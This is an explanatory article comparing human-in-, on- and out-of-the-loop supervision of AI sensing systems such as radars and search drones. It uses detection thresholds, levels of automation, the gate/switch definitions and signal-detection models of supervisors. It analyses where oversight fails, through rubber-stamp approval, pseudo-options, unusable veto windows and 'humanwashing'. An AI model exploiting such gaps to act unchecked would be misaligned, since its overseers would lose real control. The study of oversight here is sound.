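# Human-on-the-loop supervision of AI-assisted sensing systems, compared with human-in-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop designs

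## The sensing chain and the people who watch it

In human-on-the-loop supervision, a machine acts by default while a person, the supervisor, watches it and can stop or correct it. The arrangement is common where software interprets sensor data. For example, a car steers itself along a motorway while the driver watches the road, and a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile unless an officer cancels the engagement.

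Human-on-the-loop supervision has two main alternatives. In a human-in-the-loop design, nothing happens until a person contributes, usually by approving. In a human-out-of-the-loop design, the machine acts and nobody can correct the individual decision before it takes effect. The next section gives the precise test that separates the three. Which design suits a job depends a good deal on what the machine does with its measurements before anyone sees a result.

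### From echo to action

In a radar, for example, the antenna sends out a pulse, and some of the energy bounces off objects and returns. The receiver turns this into a list of signal strengths, one for each direction and distance. Most of them are noise. The sensing chain is the series of steps from these numbers to a response. Detection establishes whether there is an echo at a given direction and distance, and classification identifies what kind of object made it. Tracking establishes whether it is the same object as on the last sweep and where it is heading. Situation assessment then works out what all the tracks mean together, and the chain ends with a decision and an action.

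In the 1940s, radar operators did most of the detection and tracking by eye. The screen showed the receiver's output, including noise, and the operator judged whether a smudge was an aircraft or a rain cloud. The operator marked it with a grease pencil, marked it again on the next sweep, and worked out its course and speed from the marks. Software now routinely handles detection and tracking, and a modern display typically shows labeled symbols instead of smudges.

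Automation can reach much further up the chain than that. *Sense Smart, Not Hard* (Brüggenwirth, Warnke and colleagues, 2018) describes a radar architecture from the German research institute Fraunhofer FHR with three layers, based on Jens Rasmussen's 1983 model of human cognition. The bottom layer shapes the transmitted signal, then processes and classifies what comes back. The middle layer decides where to point the beam and how to allocate the radar's resources. The top layer plans missions and flight paths. A human supervises all three. The architecture shows that software could in principle handle any step of the chain, though it is a research design with example algorithms and does not show what radars in service do.

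This architecture classifies objects with a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise shapes from examples. The network slides small learned templates across the radar image and records how well each one matches at every position. A second stage shrinks the resulting maps by a factor of four, so that the exact position of a feature matters less. Later stages output a named object. A camera system works in much the same way, using pixels instead of radar echoes. The network draws a box around part of the picture and attaches a label and a score, and the system reports the box if the score is high enough.

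The supervisor at the end of such a chain sees a labeled object. The raw echo and the choices that produced the label are usually several steps earlier.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Every detector compares a measured quantity with a detection threshold and reports a target if the quantity is above it. A real target that measures above the threshold is a hit, and one that measures below it is a miss. When no target is present, noise above the threshold causes a false alarm, and noise below it results in a correct silence. The base rate is the share of all cases in which a real target is present.

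The simplest test in Brüggenwirth and colleagues is the energy detector. They use it to find out whether another transmitter is occupying a radio band, but the logic carries over to echoes. There are two hypotheses about the received signal *x*: either it is noise alone (*x* = *w*) or it is a signal plus noise (*x* = *s* + *w*). The detector adds up the received power over *n* samples, scales the sum by the noise power σ², and compares the result with a threshold:

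(2/σ²) · Σ|*x*ₖ|² > F⁻¹(1 − p_fa)

F is the chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom, which describes the left-hand side when there is only noise. The designer sets the threshold by choosing p_fa, the acceptable probability of a false alarm. The formula omits the probability of a miss because that depends on the signal's strength. The test is quick, but it detects poorly when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

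With one sample per cell, noise alone exceeds a threshold of *t* times the average noise power with probability e^(−t). If a target's echo is on average ten times as strong as the noise and fluctuates randomly from one look to the next, as echoes from a turning aircraft do, a cell containing a target exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−t/11). In this example, the radar checks 10,000 cells, of which 100 contain a target, a base rate of 1%. The numbers are invented and rounded, but the formulas are standard.

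| Threshold (× average noise power) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 53 | 47 | 10 | 84% |
| 4.6 | 66 | 34 | 99 | 40% |
| 2.3 | 81 | 19 | 990 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold catches more targets but causes more false alarms, and the number of false alarms per extra target also rises. Going from the first row to the second catches 13 more targets and adds about 90 false alarms, or roughly seven per target. Going from the second to the third catches 15 more and adds about 890, or close to sixty per target. The best row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The designer has to decide that, and the answer will differ between a missile warning and a burglar alarm.

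The base rate matters just as much and is easier to forget. If the threshold stays at the middle setting but only 10 of the 10,000 cells contain a target, the radar produces about 7 hits and 100 false alarms. Roughly one report in sixteen is then real, compared with two in five before, even though the detector has not changed. A manufacturer can therefore quote accurate hit and false-alarm rates for a system, and the person watching it may still find that nearly every alarm is false because real targets are rare where that person works.

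Reducing false alarms without missing more targets requires a cleaner separation between the things the detector has to tell apart. Brüggenwirth and colleagues compared a standard radar pulse with one shaped to bring out the difference between two classes of target, and the shaped pulse gave a lower false-alarm rate for the same probability of detection. Shaping the pulse requires advance knowledge of how the targets respond, which they concede is often hard to obtain in practice.

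### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The idea of a person supervising a machine that senses and acts on its own took shape in work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles with manipulator arms and sensors in tasks such as search and object recovery. Divers were reaching their limits of depth and safety, and no robot could do the work alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer at the remote end closes the loop between sensors and motors for short periods, while a person sets its goals, monitors it, and reprograms it or takes over when needed.

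In the late 1970s, the operator of one experimental arm taught it to unscrew a nut by moving it through the steps and pressing a button to record each position. After every turn, the arm pulled gently on the nut. If it met resistance, the nut was still on the bolt and the program repeated the cycle. The operator could watch and step in by grabbing the control stick or pressing a stop button. Taking over was awkward because the operator's control arm and the working arm had usually drifted into different positions, and the system had to correct the mismatch before doing anything else.

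A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Much of the time, though, the supervisor has only monitoring to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) already described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

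Sheridan and Verplank also proposed a scale of levels of automation. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts that they wanted to counter the habit of the time, when people tended to describe a system as either automated or not. The well-known form of the scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. From 2 to 4 the computer offers options, first many, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, at 8 it reports only on request, at 9 it reports only when its own program calls for a report, and at 10 it acts without reference to the person. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of a person's silence, which blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

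Critics complained, fairly, that the scale did not help designers choose a level, although Sheridan and Verplank had never intended it to. It did give people a better question to debate. Pilots and air traffic controllers had argued for years about whether operators should stay "in the loop", and an article in SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, recasts this dispute as a question of which level to use.

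A single number leaves out a lot when the system is a chain. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four types of function, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Two cars might have the same camera, radar and pedestrian-recognition software, but one sounds a warning and leaves the braking to the driver, while the other brakes by itself. The cars are equally automated in the first two stages but differ widely in the last two. Calling the second car "more automated" is true but not very helpful, because it doesn't specify which stages still need a person.

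The split also affects how much human approval is worth. An officer who must approve every shot controls the last stage, but if someone else's software has done all the detecting and classifying, the officer is approving its conclusion, often without an independent view of the evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues make the related point that automation in general changes what people do, rather than simply reducing their work.

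### Where the loop words come from

The loop was originally an engineering concept. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it measures next. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. In the second phase, engineers applied the mathematics of such closed loops to whole systems that included a human operator. They treated the human in the loop as a component, much like a motor or an amplifier, and the phrase did not imply safety.

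As more of these loops became automatic, writers on aircraft, vehicles and weapons began using "on the loop" to describe a person who could step in but did not have to. By 2009, US Air Force planners were using "man on the loop" to describe supervisory control of unmanned aircraft. The Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014), a later vision for remotely piloted aircraft, superseded their plan, but the phrase remained in use.

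Campaigners then brought these terms into public debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorted robotic weapons into three groups. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input or interaction. The proposed ban also covered weapons with a human nominally on the loop if the supervision was "so limited" that they were effectively out-of-the-loop weapons, a point that later users of the three labels often omit.

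A US Defense Department directive of the same year classified these weapons differently. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of that policy, the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" corresponds to the on-the-loop weapon, but the directive treats it as one kind of "autonomous weapon system". The same air-defence battery, with an officer at the console, is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition and may or may not be a fully autonomous one under the campaigners'. The Pentagon's category depends on what the machine can do once someone switches it on, while the campaigners also consider whether the officer's supervision is meaningful. Their approach seems better, though their definition does not say how limited supervision must be for a weapon to count as fully autonomous. Some of their opponents agreed that supervision has to be meaningful.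 *Losing Humanity* cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

The terms spread from weapons to AI policy, where their meanings have become looser. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that "human in the loop" now serves mainly to make a system sound safe. Companies also have a legal reason to use the phrase. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so involving a person anywhere in the process can take a system outside them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires effective "human oversight", but Wilson and colleagues find it still unclear what that means in practice. Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" to describe a person giving feedback while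 a model is learning, which provides no oversight of the finished system's decisions.

Wilson and colleagues also say that most decision systems contain no loop, since information flows in, a decision comes out, and nothing returns to the source. This objection applies less to sensing systems than to systems such as software that scores loan applications. A radar that redirects its beam after a detection has a loop in the full engineering sense, and so does a car that brakes and then measures the distance again. The objection applies better to a baggage scanner that flags a suitcase once and moves on to the next.

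Their other distinction, between being kept informed and being in control, is harder to set aside. When a colleague keeps someone "in the loop", that person receives information and normally doesn't have to act. A person in a control loop gives instructions that change what the machine does next. Someone can be in one loop without being in the other, which has made the phrase "out of the loop" ambiguous. In the weapons debate it describes a design in which no person can correct the individual decision in time. In human factors research, including a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris that Wilson and colleagues discuss, it describes a person who has lost track of what the automation is doing and struggles to notice a failure or take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

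A supervisor with a working stop button may be out of the loop in the second sense after an uneventful hour, even though the design is still human-on-the-loop. The same can happen to an operator who must approve every action, if they approve a long run of correct suggestions without really looking at them.

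## How the three designs differ

"In", "on" and "out of" the loop describe a person's position, but people use them for quite different roles. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who watches an automated process and corrects its mistakes, where a weapons researcher would say "on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human-in-the-loop" to separate origins in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) look at cause instead of position, asking what the system would have done without the person.

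### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution, and they compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, meaning when nobody outside the process intervenes, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override that output, or alter the process itself. They compare this person to a switch, because the person can redirect a process that runs anyway.

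The definitions cover all the ways a process could run, so a single run may not show which one applies. If an officer presses a button and a radar drops a track, the officer caused that result under either design. Baum and Laux explain that an approver is necessary for every output, while a supervisor is necessary only for the outputs the supervisor changes. Which role the officer has depends on what the radar does when nobody presses anything.

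In a human-out-of-the-loop design, to use Baum and Laux's terms, nobody can divert an individual decision from its default course, though they do not define the design themselves. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) suggests such a design for situations where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

### A drone over a river

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a system in which several camera drones search a river for a drowning person. Each drone analyses its images with an onboard vision model. When the model's confidence in a sighting passes a set threshold, the drone alerts the commander and starts tracking. The commander looks at the images and confirms or rejects the sighting. At a low autonomy setting, the drone waits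 for confirmation before tracking. Agrawal and colleagues developed these arrangements with firefighters and other emergency responders but had not yet tested the modelled interactions in flight, so the paper illustrates how designers can allocate decisions without measuring how well commanders make them.

DroneResponse has both a gate setting and a switch setting. A hypothetical third version completes the comparison. In it, the drone has flown into a canyon, lost its radio link and started tracking, and nobody can call it off. In all three designs, the model has just reported a person in the water.

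| Design | Commander agrees | Commander disagrees | Commander does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: the drone waits for confirmation | Tracks | Does not track | Does not track |
| On the loop: the drone tracks unless cancelled | Tracks | Starts tracking, then stops | Tracks |
| Out of the loop: nobody can cancel | Tracks | Tracks | Tracks |

An attentive commander gets almost the same result from the gate (human-in-the-loop) as from the switch (human-on-the-loop). The results differ in the last column. If she misses the alert because she is on the radio to the boat crew, the gate leaves a real victim untracked, while the switch may leave a drone following a floating log.

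Waiting for a human can also slow a system down. In the search model of *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), one operator supervises a fleet, and a drone that makes a high-confidence detection stops searching and waits for the operator to deal with it. An unanswered request therefore delays the search even if the detection was wrong.

The switch works tolerably for tracking because tracking goes on for minutes, so a commander who cancels after ten seconds loses ten seconds of searching. But the drone can't take back a flotation device once it has dropped it. Requesting approval after the drop is what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls notification rather than control. For an action like this, an on-the-loop design needs a veto window, a period between announcing the action and carrying it out.

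### From approval to veto

Sheridan and Verplank's scale presents the step from approval at level 5 to veto at level 6 as one more increase in the machine's authority, like the earlier step from a short list of options to a single suggestion. Baum and Laux object that this step changes the person's causal role from gate to switch, and that the numbering does not show the change.

Levels 5 and 6 seem to differ in kind. At level 5 the system acts only after a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Lengthening the veto window from ten seconds to ten minutes, or even a day, gives the person more chance to object, but the system still acts if they don't respond. An action at level 6 therefore doesn't show that the person agreed, since they may have looked away or lost the connection.

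How the person behaves matters more than how the design is structured. A diligent supervisor with plenty of time may stop about as many bad actions as a diligent approver, and an approver who approves everything stops none. The difference in structure therefore does not make one design better than the other, but it does determine what happens when the person stops responding. A system that needs approval then takes no action, while a system that acts unless stopped goes ahead.

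By the same reasoning, there is another break between levels 6 and 7, though Baum and Laux do not discuss it. At level 7 the computer acts and reports afterwards, so if the action is irreversible, the person can only influence later decisions.

### Several designs in one system

Baum and Laux apply their test to one process at a time, so the answer depends on how one divides up the system. Their example is a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes, but can't affect an emergency stop once it begins.

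DroneResponse has a similar mixture. At the higher autonomy setting, the drone is already tracking when the commander confirms the sighting, so her confirmation doesn't affect the tracking. But it is a gate for the boat, because in the planned sequence of a rescue she then notifies an incident commander, who sends the boat. When a tracking drone's battery runs low, the drones choose a replacement among themselves, and the operator may assign a different one, which makes the operator a switch.

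The mixture can also change during a mission. Agrawal and colleagues attach permissions to each role, and the operator can grant or withdraw them while the drones are flying. If bad weather makes the vision model less reliable, for example, the operator can withdraw permission to track without confirmation, so that tracking has to wait for approval. However, earlier research cited by Agrawal and colleagues found that frequent changes of autonomy level reduced operators' situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what was going on.

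Some processes fit neither definition until someone divides them further. Suppose a drone tracks by itself when the model is at least 90% confident and asks the commander when confidence is between 60% and 90%. The commander is neither a gate nor a switch for tracking as a whole, because only some outputs need a person, so the two confidence ranges have to be treated as separate processes. The model in *Advising Agent* has to be divided too. Its drones wait for the operator after a high-confidence detection, but they dismiss a doubtful one by themselves if further scanning doesn't raise the confidence. A seller could truthfully say that this system has a human in the loop, and a buyer might not realise that the claim covers only the reports, not the dismissals.

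### Before, during and after

Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop supervision by when the person acts. In synchronous supervision, which is what most people mean by a human on the loop, the person watches the system and can change a decision before it takes effect. In asynchronous supervision, the person reviews logs or audits at intervals and corrects how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory supervision, the person sets limits before the system acts, such as what it may do and when it must hand over to a person. A rescue service might set a drone's confidence threshold before a mission, cancel a false sighting during it, and use the recorded mistakes to retrain the vision model afterwards.

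Supervision is synchronous if the reviewer can still change the decision, however long the review takes. Baum and Laux therefore count a review as synchronous with a delay when an agency holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed them. Someone who reads the log one minute after an irreversible action is supervising asynchronously.

Only synchronous supervision can change an individual decision. A system can therefore be human-out-of-the-loop for every individual decision while a person remains on the loop of the whole process, in Baum and Laux's sense. In their car example, the driver can't interrupt emergency braking but has anticipatory control if they can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Calling this "human on the loop" could mislead, because the term suggests that someone could have interrupted the braking.

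Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a case of asynchronous supervision for three months. Eight university tutors reviewed logs from a chat assistant used by 159 statistics students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the tutors' feedback changed the model only once. Changes to the interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. The study involved only eight tutors and a chat assistant instead of a sensor, so it is a limited guide to other settings. Faas and colleagues classify the tutors as on the loop, but that label is questionable because the tutors' corrections could not reach the system for most of the term.

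Anticipatory supervision is attractive where a system takes too many small actions for anyone to follow. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the idea for software agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. They argue that there is little point in delegating work if a person must review every action, but that reviewing only overall patterns allows some harm before a pattern shows. They propose that the person write down rules, values and conditions for handing back control, let the agent work within them, then inspect the results and revise the rules. The hand-back conditions bring in a supervisor during the task, so the approach supplements live supervision. For the drone, one such condition might be to call the commander whenever two drones report what could be the same victim in different places.

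Every machine has settings that someone chose in advance, so Baum and Laux need a way to tell anticipatory supervision from ordinary design. They require that the person act during the system's service life, with a specific use in mind, and be able to revise the choice after seeing how the system behaves. The last requirement is weak, because a sensitivity menu that nobody has opened since installation would seem to meet it. Baum and colleagues require more. In their account, inspection and revision are part of the supervisor's job, and poor inspection is one way to fail at it.

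### Watching and doing nothing

A supervisor can do the job well without intervening for hours. Suppose the drone starts tracking, and the commander looks at the video, sees a swimmer in trouble and does not intervene. The drone does what it would have done if she had not been watching. Baum and Laux accept that her decision not to intervene made no causal difference to this output.

They argue that her attention had value. If the drone had been following a log, she would have cancelled, which would not have happened if she had been away. They argue that much of effective oversight consists of changing what would happen if the system made an error. She also vouches for the sighting, which matters to the people in the boat.

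A record of correct sightings looks the same whether or not the commander was watching. A year without cancellations could mean that the drone made no mistakes or that nobody looked. Distinguishing the two requires finding out what the commander does when the drone is wrong.

Her role changes if the drone needs her approval before it may track, even though she might look at the same video for the same few seconds and reach the same conclusion. Baum and Laux apply this distinction to any mandatory sign-off, however routine.

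### Cases that strain the definitions

An operator who approves 200 detections in a row without looking at them is in the loop, because each detection needed the click. Baum and Laux say that such a person provides no meaningful oversight. They also define human oversight as a switch role, which means that approving detections, however carefully, is not oversight. They argue that the approver is a working part of the process and may lack the distance to criticise it, and they suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. The worry is fair, but the definition seems too strict. An approver who studies each image and rejects the logs is reducing risk in the most direct way available, and it would be odd not to call that oversight just because the drone had to wait for approval.

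A very short veto window is harder to classify. Baum and Laux's definition of a human on the loop requires only that an intervention could change the output. Taken literally, this would include a system with a veto window of a fifth of a second, since someone might happen to press the button in time. They clearly don't intend this, because they write that in emergency braking the driver is "not meaningfully" a synchronous supervisor. But "meaningfully" adds a standard of human ability that isn't in their definition.

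In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the causal power to make a relevant difference, know enough to see when and how to act, have enough self-control to follow through, and want to reduce the risk. They use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button. A veto window that no human could use is also a pseudo-option, and a system that offers no other control over a decision is human-out-of-the-loop for that decision, even if its screen suggests otherwise.

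The classification therefore depends on the operator's workload as well as the software. A commander watching one drone may have time to cancel a drop, but may not have time when watching six with the same button and countdown. The system is designed as on-the-loop in both cases, but with six drones she may in practice be out of the loop for some of them.

A supervisor who sees only the machine's output can still pass the causal test. Suppose a commander's tablet shows a map with a symbol labeled "person, 91%" and no video. She passes because she can cancel at any time, but she has no grounds for cancelling. Baum and Laux address this kind of problem with a separate distinction between judgements a person forms independently and judgements a person forms through the machine. A judgement is independent if the person could in principle have reached it by other means. A warehouse supervisor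 who watches robots on camera and draws on personal knowledge of logistics passes this test. A hospital clinician whose own sense of danger has been shaped by long use of a warning system fails it, even when overriding an alert.

The test is hard to apply to the commander. In principle she could judge independently by walking to the bank and looking at the river, but during the rescue she can't, and she has only the symbol. Sterz and colleagues' condition about knowledge is easier to apply because it concerns what she knows when she has to decide. By that standard, she can cancel but doesn't know enough to use that power well. DroneResponse greatly reduces this problem by showing the commander the drone's imagery, though she still sees only what the camera covers.

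### Does a better definition prevent humanwashing?

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson and colleagues accept loop language for robotic control and for models that learn from human feedback, but object to its indiscriminate use for decision systems. They argue that describing a person as "in", "on" or "next to" a loop explains little about what the person does and reduces a complicated arrangement to a position on a single scale. They would rather know who takes part, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They treat which side acts by default as only one dimension among many.

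Baum and Laux agree that the spatial metaphor obscures more than it explains. They keep the familiar labels but tie them to what the system does if the person does nothing. Anyone with access to the system can check this by leaving the console unattended during a trial. Asking what happens without human input also exposes gaps that the label "human-on-the-loop" covers up. For example, Agrawal and colleagues write that the drone decides whether to request a flotation device, and then that the incident commander decides whether the victim could use one. It is unclear whether a second drone delivers the device if the commander says nothing.

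The test addresses the part of the objection that concerns vagueness. It does much less about what people actually do, and Baum and Laux acknowledge that their categories do not guarantee effective oversight. A company could adopt their definitions, accurately describe its product as human-on-the-loop, and still give a false impression of safety. For example, two rescue services could fly the same drone with the same settings, but commanders at one might cancel most false sightings within seconds while those at the other leave the tablet in the truck. Both services would get the same label because both have a working switch. Wilson and colleagues propose observing people at work and counting how often they override the machine, which would soon reveal the difference.

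## Which sensor errors each design can stop

The override rate measures how often a supervisor disagrees with the machine, but not how often the supervisor is right. If a commander cancels half of a drone's sightings, the cancelled sightings may be logs or people who are drowning. To find out, an evaluator has to treat the commander as a second detector, with her own hits and false alarms, and work out how her errors combine with the machine's.

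### The supervisor as a detector

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective human oversight in general, and they propose using signal detection theory to describe how people detect errors. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell an error from a correct output, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence.

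The signal a supervisor has to detect is the machine's error. If a drone reports a person and the water contains only a log, the commander scores a hit by rejecting the report. If the drone correctly reports a swimmer and she rejects the report, she has raised a false alarm.

Suppose that every alert arouses some amount of suspicion in her. False alerts usually arouse more than true ones, but the amounts overlap. In the basic version of the theory, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automatic alarms, the two sets of amounts follow bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The response criterion, *c*, marks the level of suspicion at which she rejects. Both follow from two rates that an observer can count:

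d′ = z(share of false alerts rejected) − z(share of true alerts rejected)

*c* = −½ · [z(share of false alerts rejected) + z(share of true alerts rejected)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A positive *c* means she is reluctant to reject, and a negative *c* means she rejects readily.

A commander who rejects 80% of false alerts and 5% of true ones has a d′ of about 2.5 and a *c* of about 0.4. A colleague who rejects 95% of false alerts and 20% of true ones has the same d′ but a *c* of about −0.4, which means the colleague is more suspicious but no better at telling swimmers from logs. If each receives 209 alerts, of which 9 are true, the commander judges 81% correctly and the colleague 94%, while someone who rejected every alert without looking would judge 96% correctly.

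Accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as supervisors, points out that an accuracy score can change because the supervisor has become better at telling errors from correct outputs or because it has become more suspicious. These two causes call for opposite changes to the design. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) holds the false-alarm rate constant in its model of human and automated checking for much the same reason, since a checker could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

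Langer and colleagues mainly extend this account from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Whether the water contained a swimmer is a matter of fact, but unfairness depends on a standard that someone has to choose first. Suppose a vision model detects a smaller share of swimmers in dark clothing. An overseer who demands equal hit rates for everyone would call that an error, while one who demands that alerts be equally likely to be correct for everyone might not. Langer and colleagues also sort the influences on sensitivity (d′) and bias into those from the task, the system and the person, so sensitivity does not depend on the supervisor alone.

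### What silence does to an alert

Calculating the combined performance of person and machine requires five quantities. *H* is the machine's hit rate and *F* is its false-alarm rate. The person responds in time to a share *q* of the alerts and, when she does, accepts a true alert with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*.

A human-in-the-loop system acts on a target only if the machine reports it (probability H), the person responds (*q*) and the person accepts the alert (*a*), so it acts on a share H*qa* of targets. It acts on a share F*qb* of empty scenes, where F is the machine's false-alarm rate and *b* is the probability that a person who responds accepts a false alert. A human-on-the-loop system acts on an alert unless the person responds and rejects it, which has probability *q*(1 − *a*) for a true alert and *q*(1 − *b*) for a false one. It therefore acts on a share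 H[1 − *q*(1 − *a*)] of targets and F[1 − *q*(1 − *b*)] of empty scenes. A human-out-of-the-loop system acts on every alert, so the shares are H and F.

Suppose a drone photographs 10,000 scenes along a river, and 10 of them contain a person in the water. After each alert, it descends for a closer look. This example uses the invented values H = 0.9, F = 0.02, *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.6.

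| Design | True actions | False actions | Share of actions that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: waits for approval | 5.1 | 24 | 18% |
| On the loop: proceeds unless vetoed | 8.7 | 104 | 8% |
| Out of the loop: nobody can intervene | 9 | 200 | 4% |

The last row looks poor because the base rate is only 0.1%, as in the radar example. The share of reports that are real, called the positive predictive value, is πH / [πH + (1 − π)F], where π is the base rate. The calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before any report, the odds of a person in the water are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by H/F, or 45, which raises them to only about 1 to 22.

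Approval multiplies the odds again, by *a*/*b*, and *q* cancels out. An approver who often fails to respond therefore loses targets, but the actions that go ahead are no less likely to be correct. Under a veto, a supervisor who often fails to respond loses hardly any targets but lets more false actions through.

If *q* = 1, the formulas for approval and veto both reduce to H*a* and F*b*, which here means 8.6 true actions and 40 false ones. A person who always answers in time therefore gets the same result from either design. Under these assumptions, the two designs differ only in how they handle alerts that nobody answers. Their results differ by H(1 − *q*) true actions and F(1 − *q*) false ones, which are the numbers of unanswered true and false alerts.

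In the example, the unanswered alerts include 3.6 swimmers and 80 empty scenes, so the veto design takes about 22 false actions for each true one. It is the better of the two designs if losing a swimmer is worse than 22 wasted descents, which is surely the case for a search drone. The choice is less obvious if each action uses up a scarce flotation device. The ratio depends only on the machine and the base rate, not on the person's skill, because she never judged these alerts.

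The supervisor's skill does matter when comparing a veto with no supervision. Her vetoes stop 96 false descents and, by mistake, 0.27 true ones, or about 355 false descents for every swimmer lost. Leaving the drone unsupervised is therefore better only if the rescue service considers losing a swimmer worse than about 355 wasted descents. That may be a reasonable view when a descent uses a minute of battery.

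Supervision is a rubber stamp when *a* and *b* are both 1. The veto design then performs the same as the unsupervised one. The approval design still blocks 40% of the alerts, but at random, because only the approver's absence stops an alert. If the approver is always there and always agrees, all three designs give the same result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that pro-forma approval gives software agents in finance more autonomy in practice than their stated configuration allows.

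### The target that the machine never reported

The drone misses one of the ten swimmers, and no value of *a*, *b* or *q* changes that. Approval and veto can both remove false alerts but can't add missing ones, because the person judges only what the machine reports. This is why every formula above begins with H or F.

To find the tenth swimmer, the commander needs an independent view, such as the live video, and a reason to examine scenes that produced no alert. About 9,790 of those scenes contained nobody. If she checked them all with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, she would send the drone down to empty water about 98 times and find at most one more person.

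The supervisor would also have good reason to doubt what she sees. In the 2019 responsibility model, the person uses a different criterion after an alarm than after no alarm, because the chance of a real target differs. In the drone example, the odds against a swimmer are about 22 to 1 after an alert and 9,790 to 1 without one. Even if she considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false action, she should act without an alert only if what she sees is at least about 98 times as likely with a swimmer present as without. A vague shape in the water is much weaker evidence than that. A supervisor who reasons perfectly will therefore leave most of the machine's misses uncorrected unless she has a clear view.

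Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested people under nearly ideal viewing conditions. In three experiments, each with 33 members of the public, participants watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked the people an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the ellipses by hand to control the mistakes. Participants saw each sequence first without ellipses, then with the original and marked images side by side, and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

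In the first experiment, faultless detection scored 95 on average. The score fell to 66 when the system missed somebody who was small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and to 54 when it missed somebody in plain sight. So participants noticed the misses and made only a modest allowance for how hard the person was to detect.

The missed person's position affected participants' ratings of the AI more than anything else. When the person was harder to see, the AI scored 36 for missing someone on the tracks within 40 metres of the train and 82 for missing someone more than 80 metres away and clear of the train's path. Participants gave lower ratings when the missed person was in more danger, even though an instruction video had told them that the AI could not judge danger and that its only job was to detect people.

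The second experiment replaced the obvious misses with false alarms, such as an ellipse around a safety vest. False alarms scored 79 and misses 65. But the two scored about the same when the person or object was clear of the train's path and more than 40 metres away. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the score by only about 6 further points, whereas a false alarm alone had lowered it by about 16 in the second.

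People who have to find the target themselves may be affected more when the AI both misses it and marks something else. Müller cites an earlier fault-detection experiment in which the AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a fault-free area instead. Together, the two errors hurt people's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. The task was difficult, and participants often overlooked the fault that the AI had missed. A supervisor of a real system is probably closer to that situation, since a false box on the screen can distract her from the real target.

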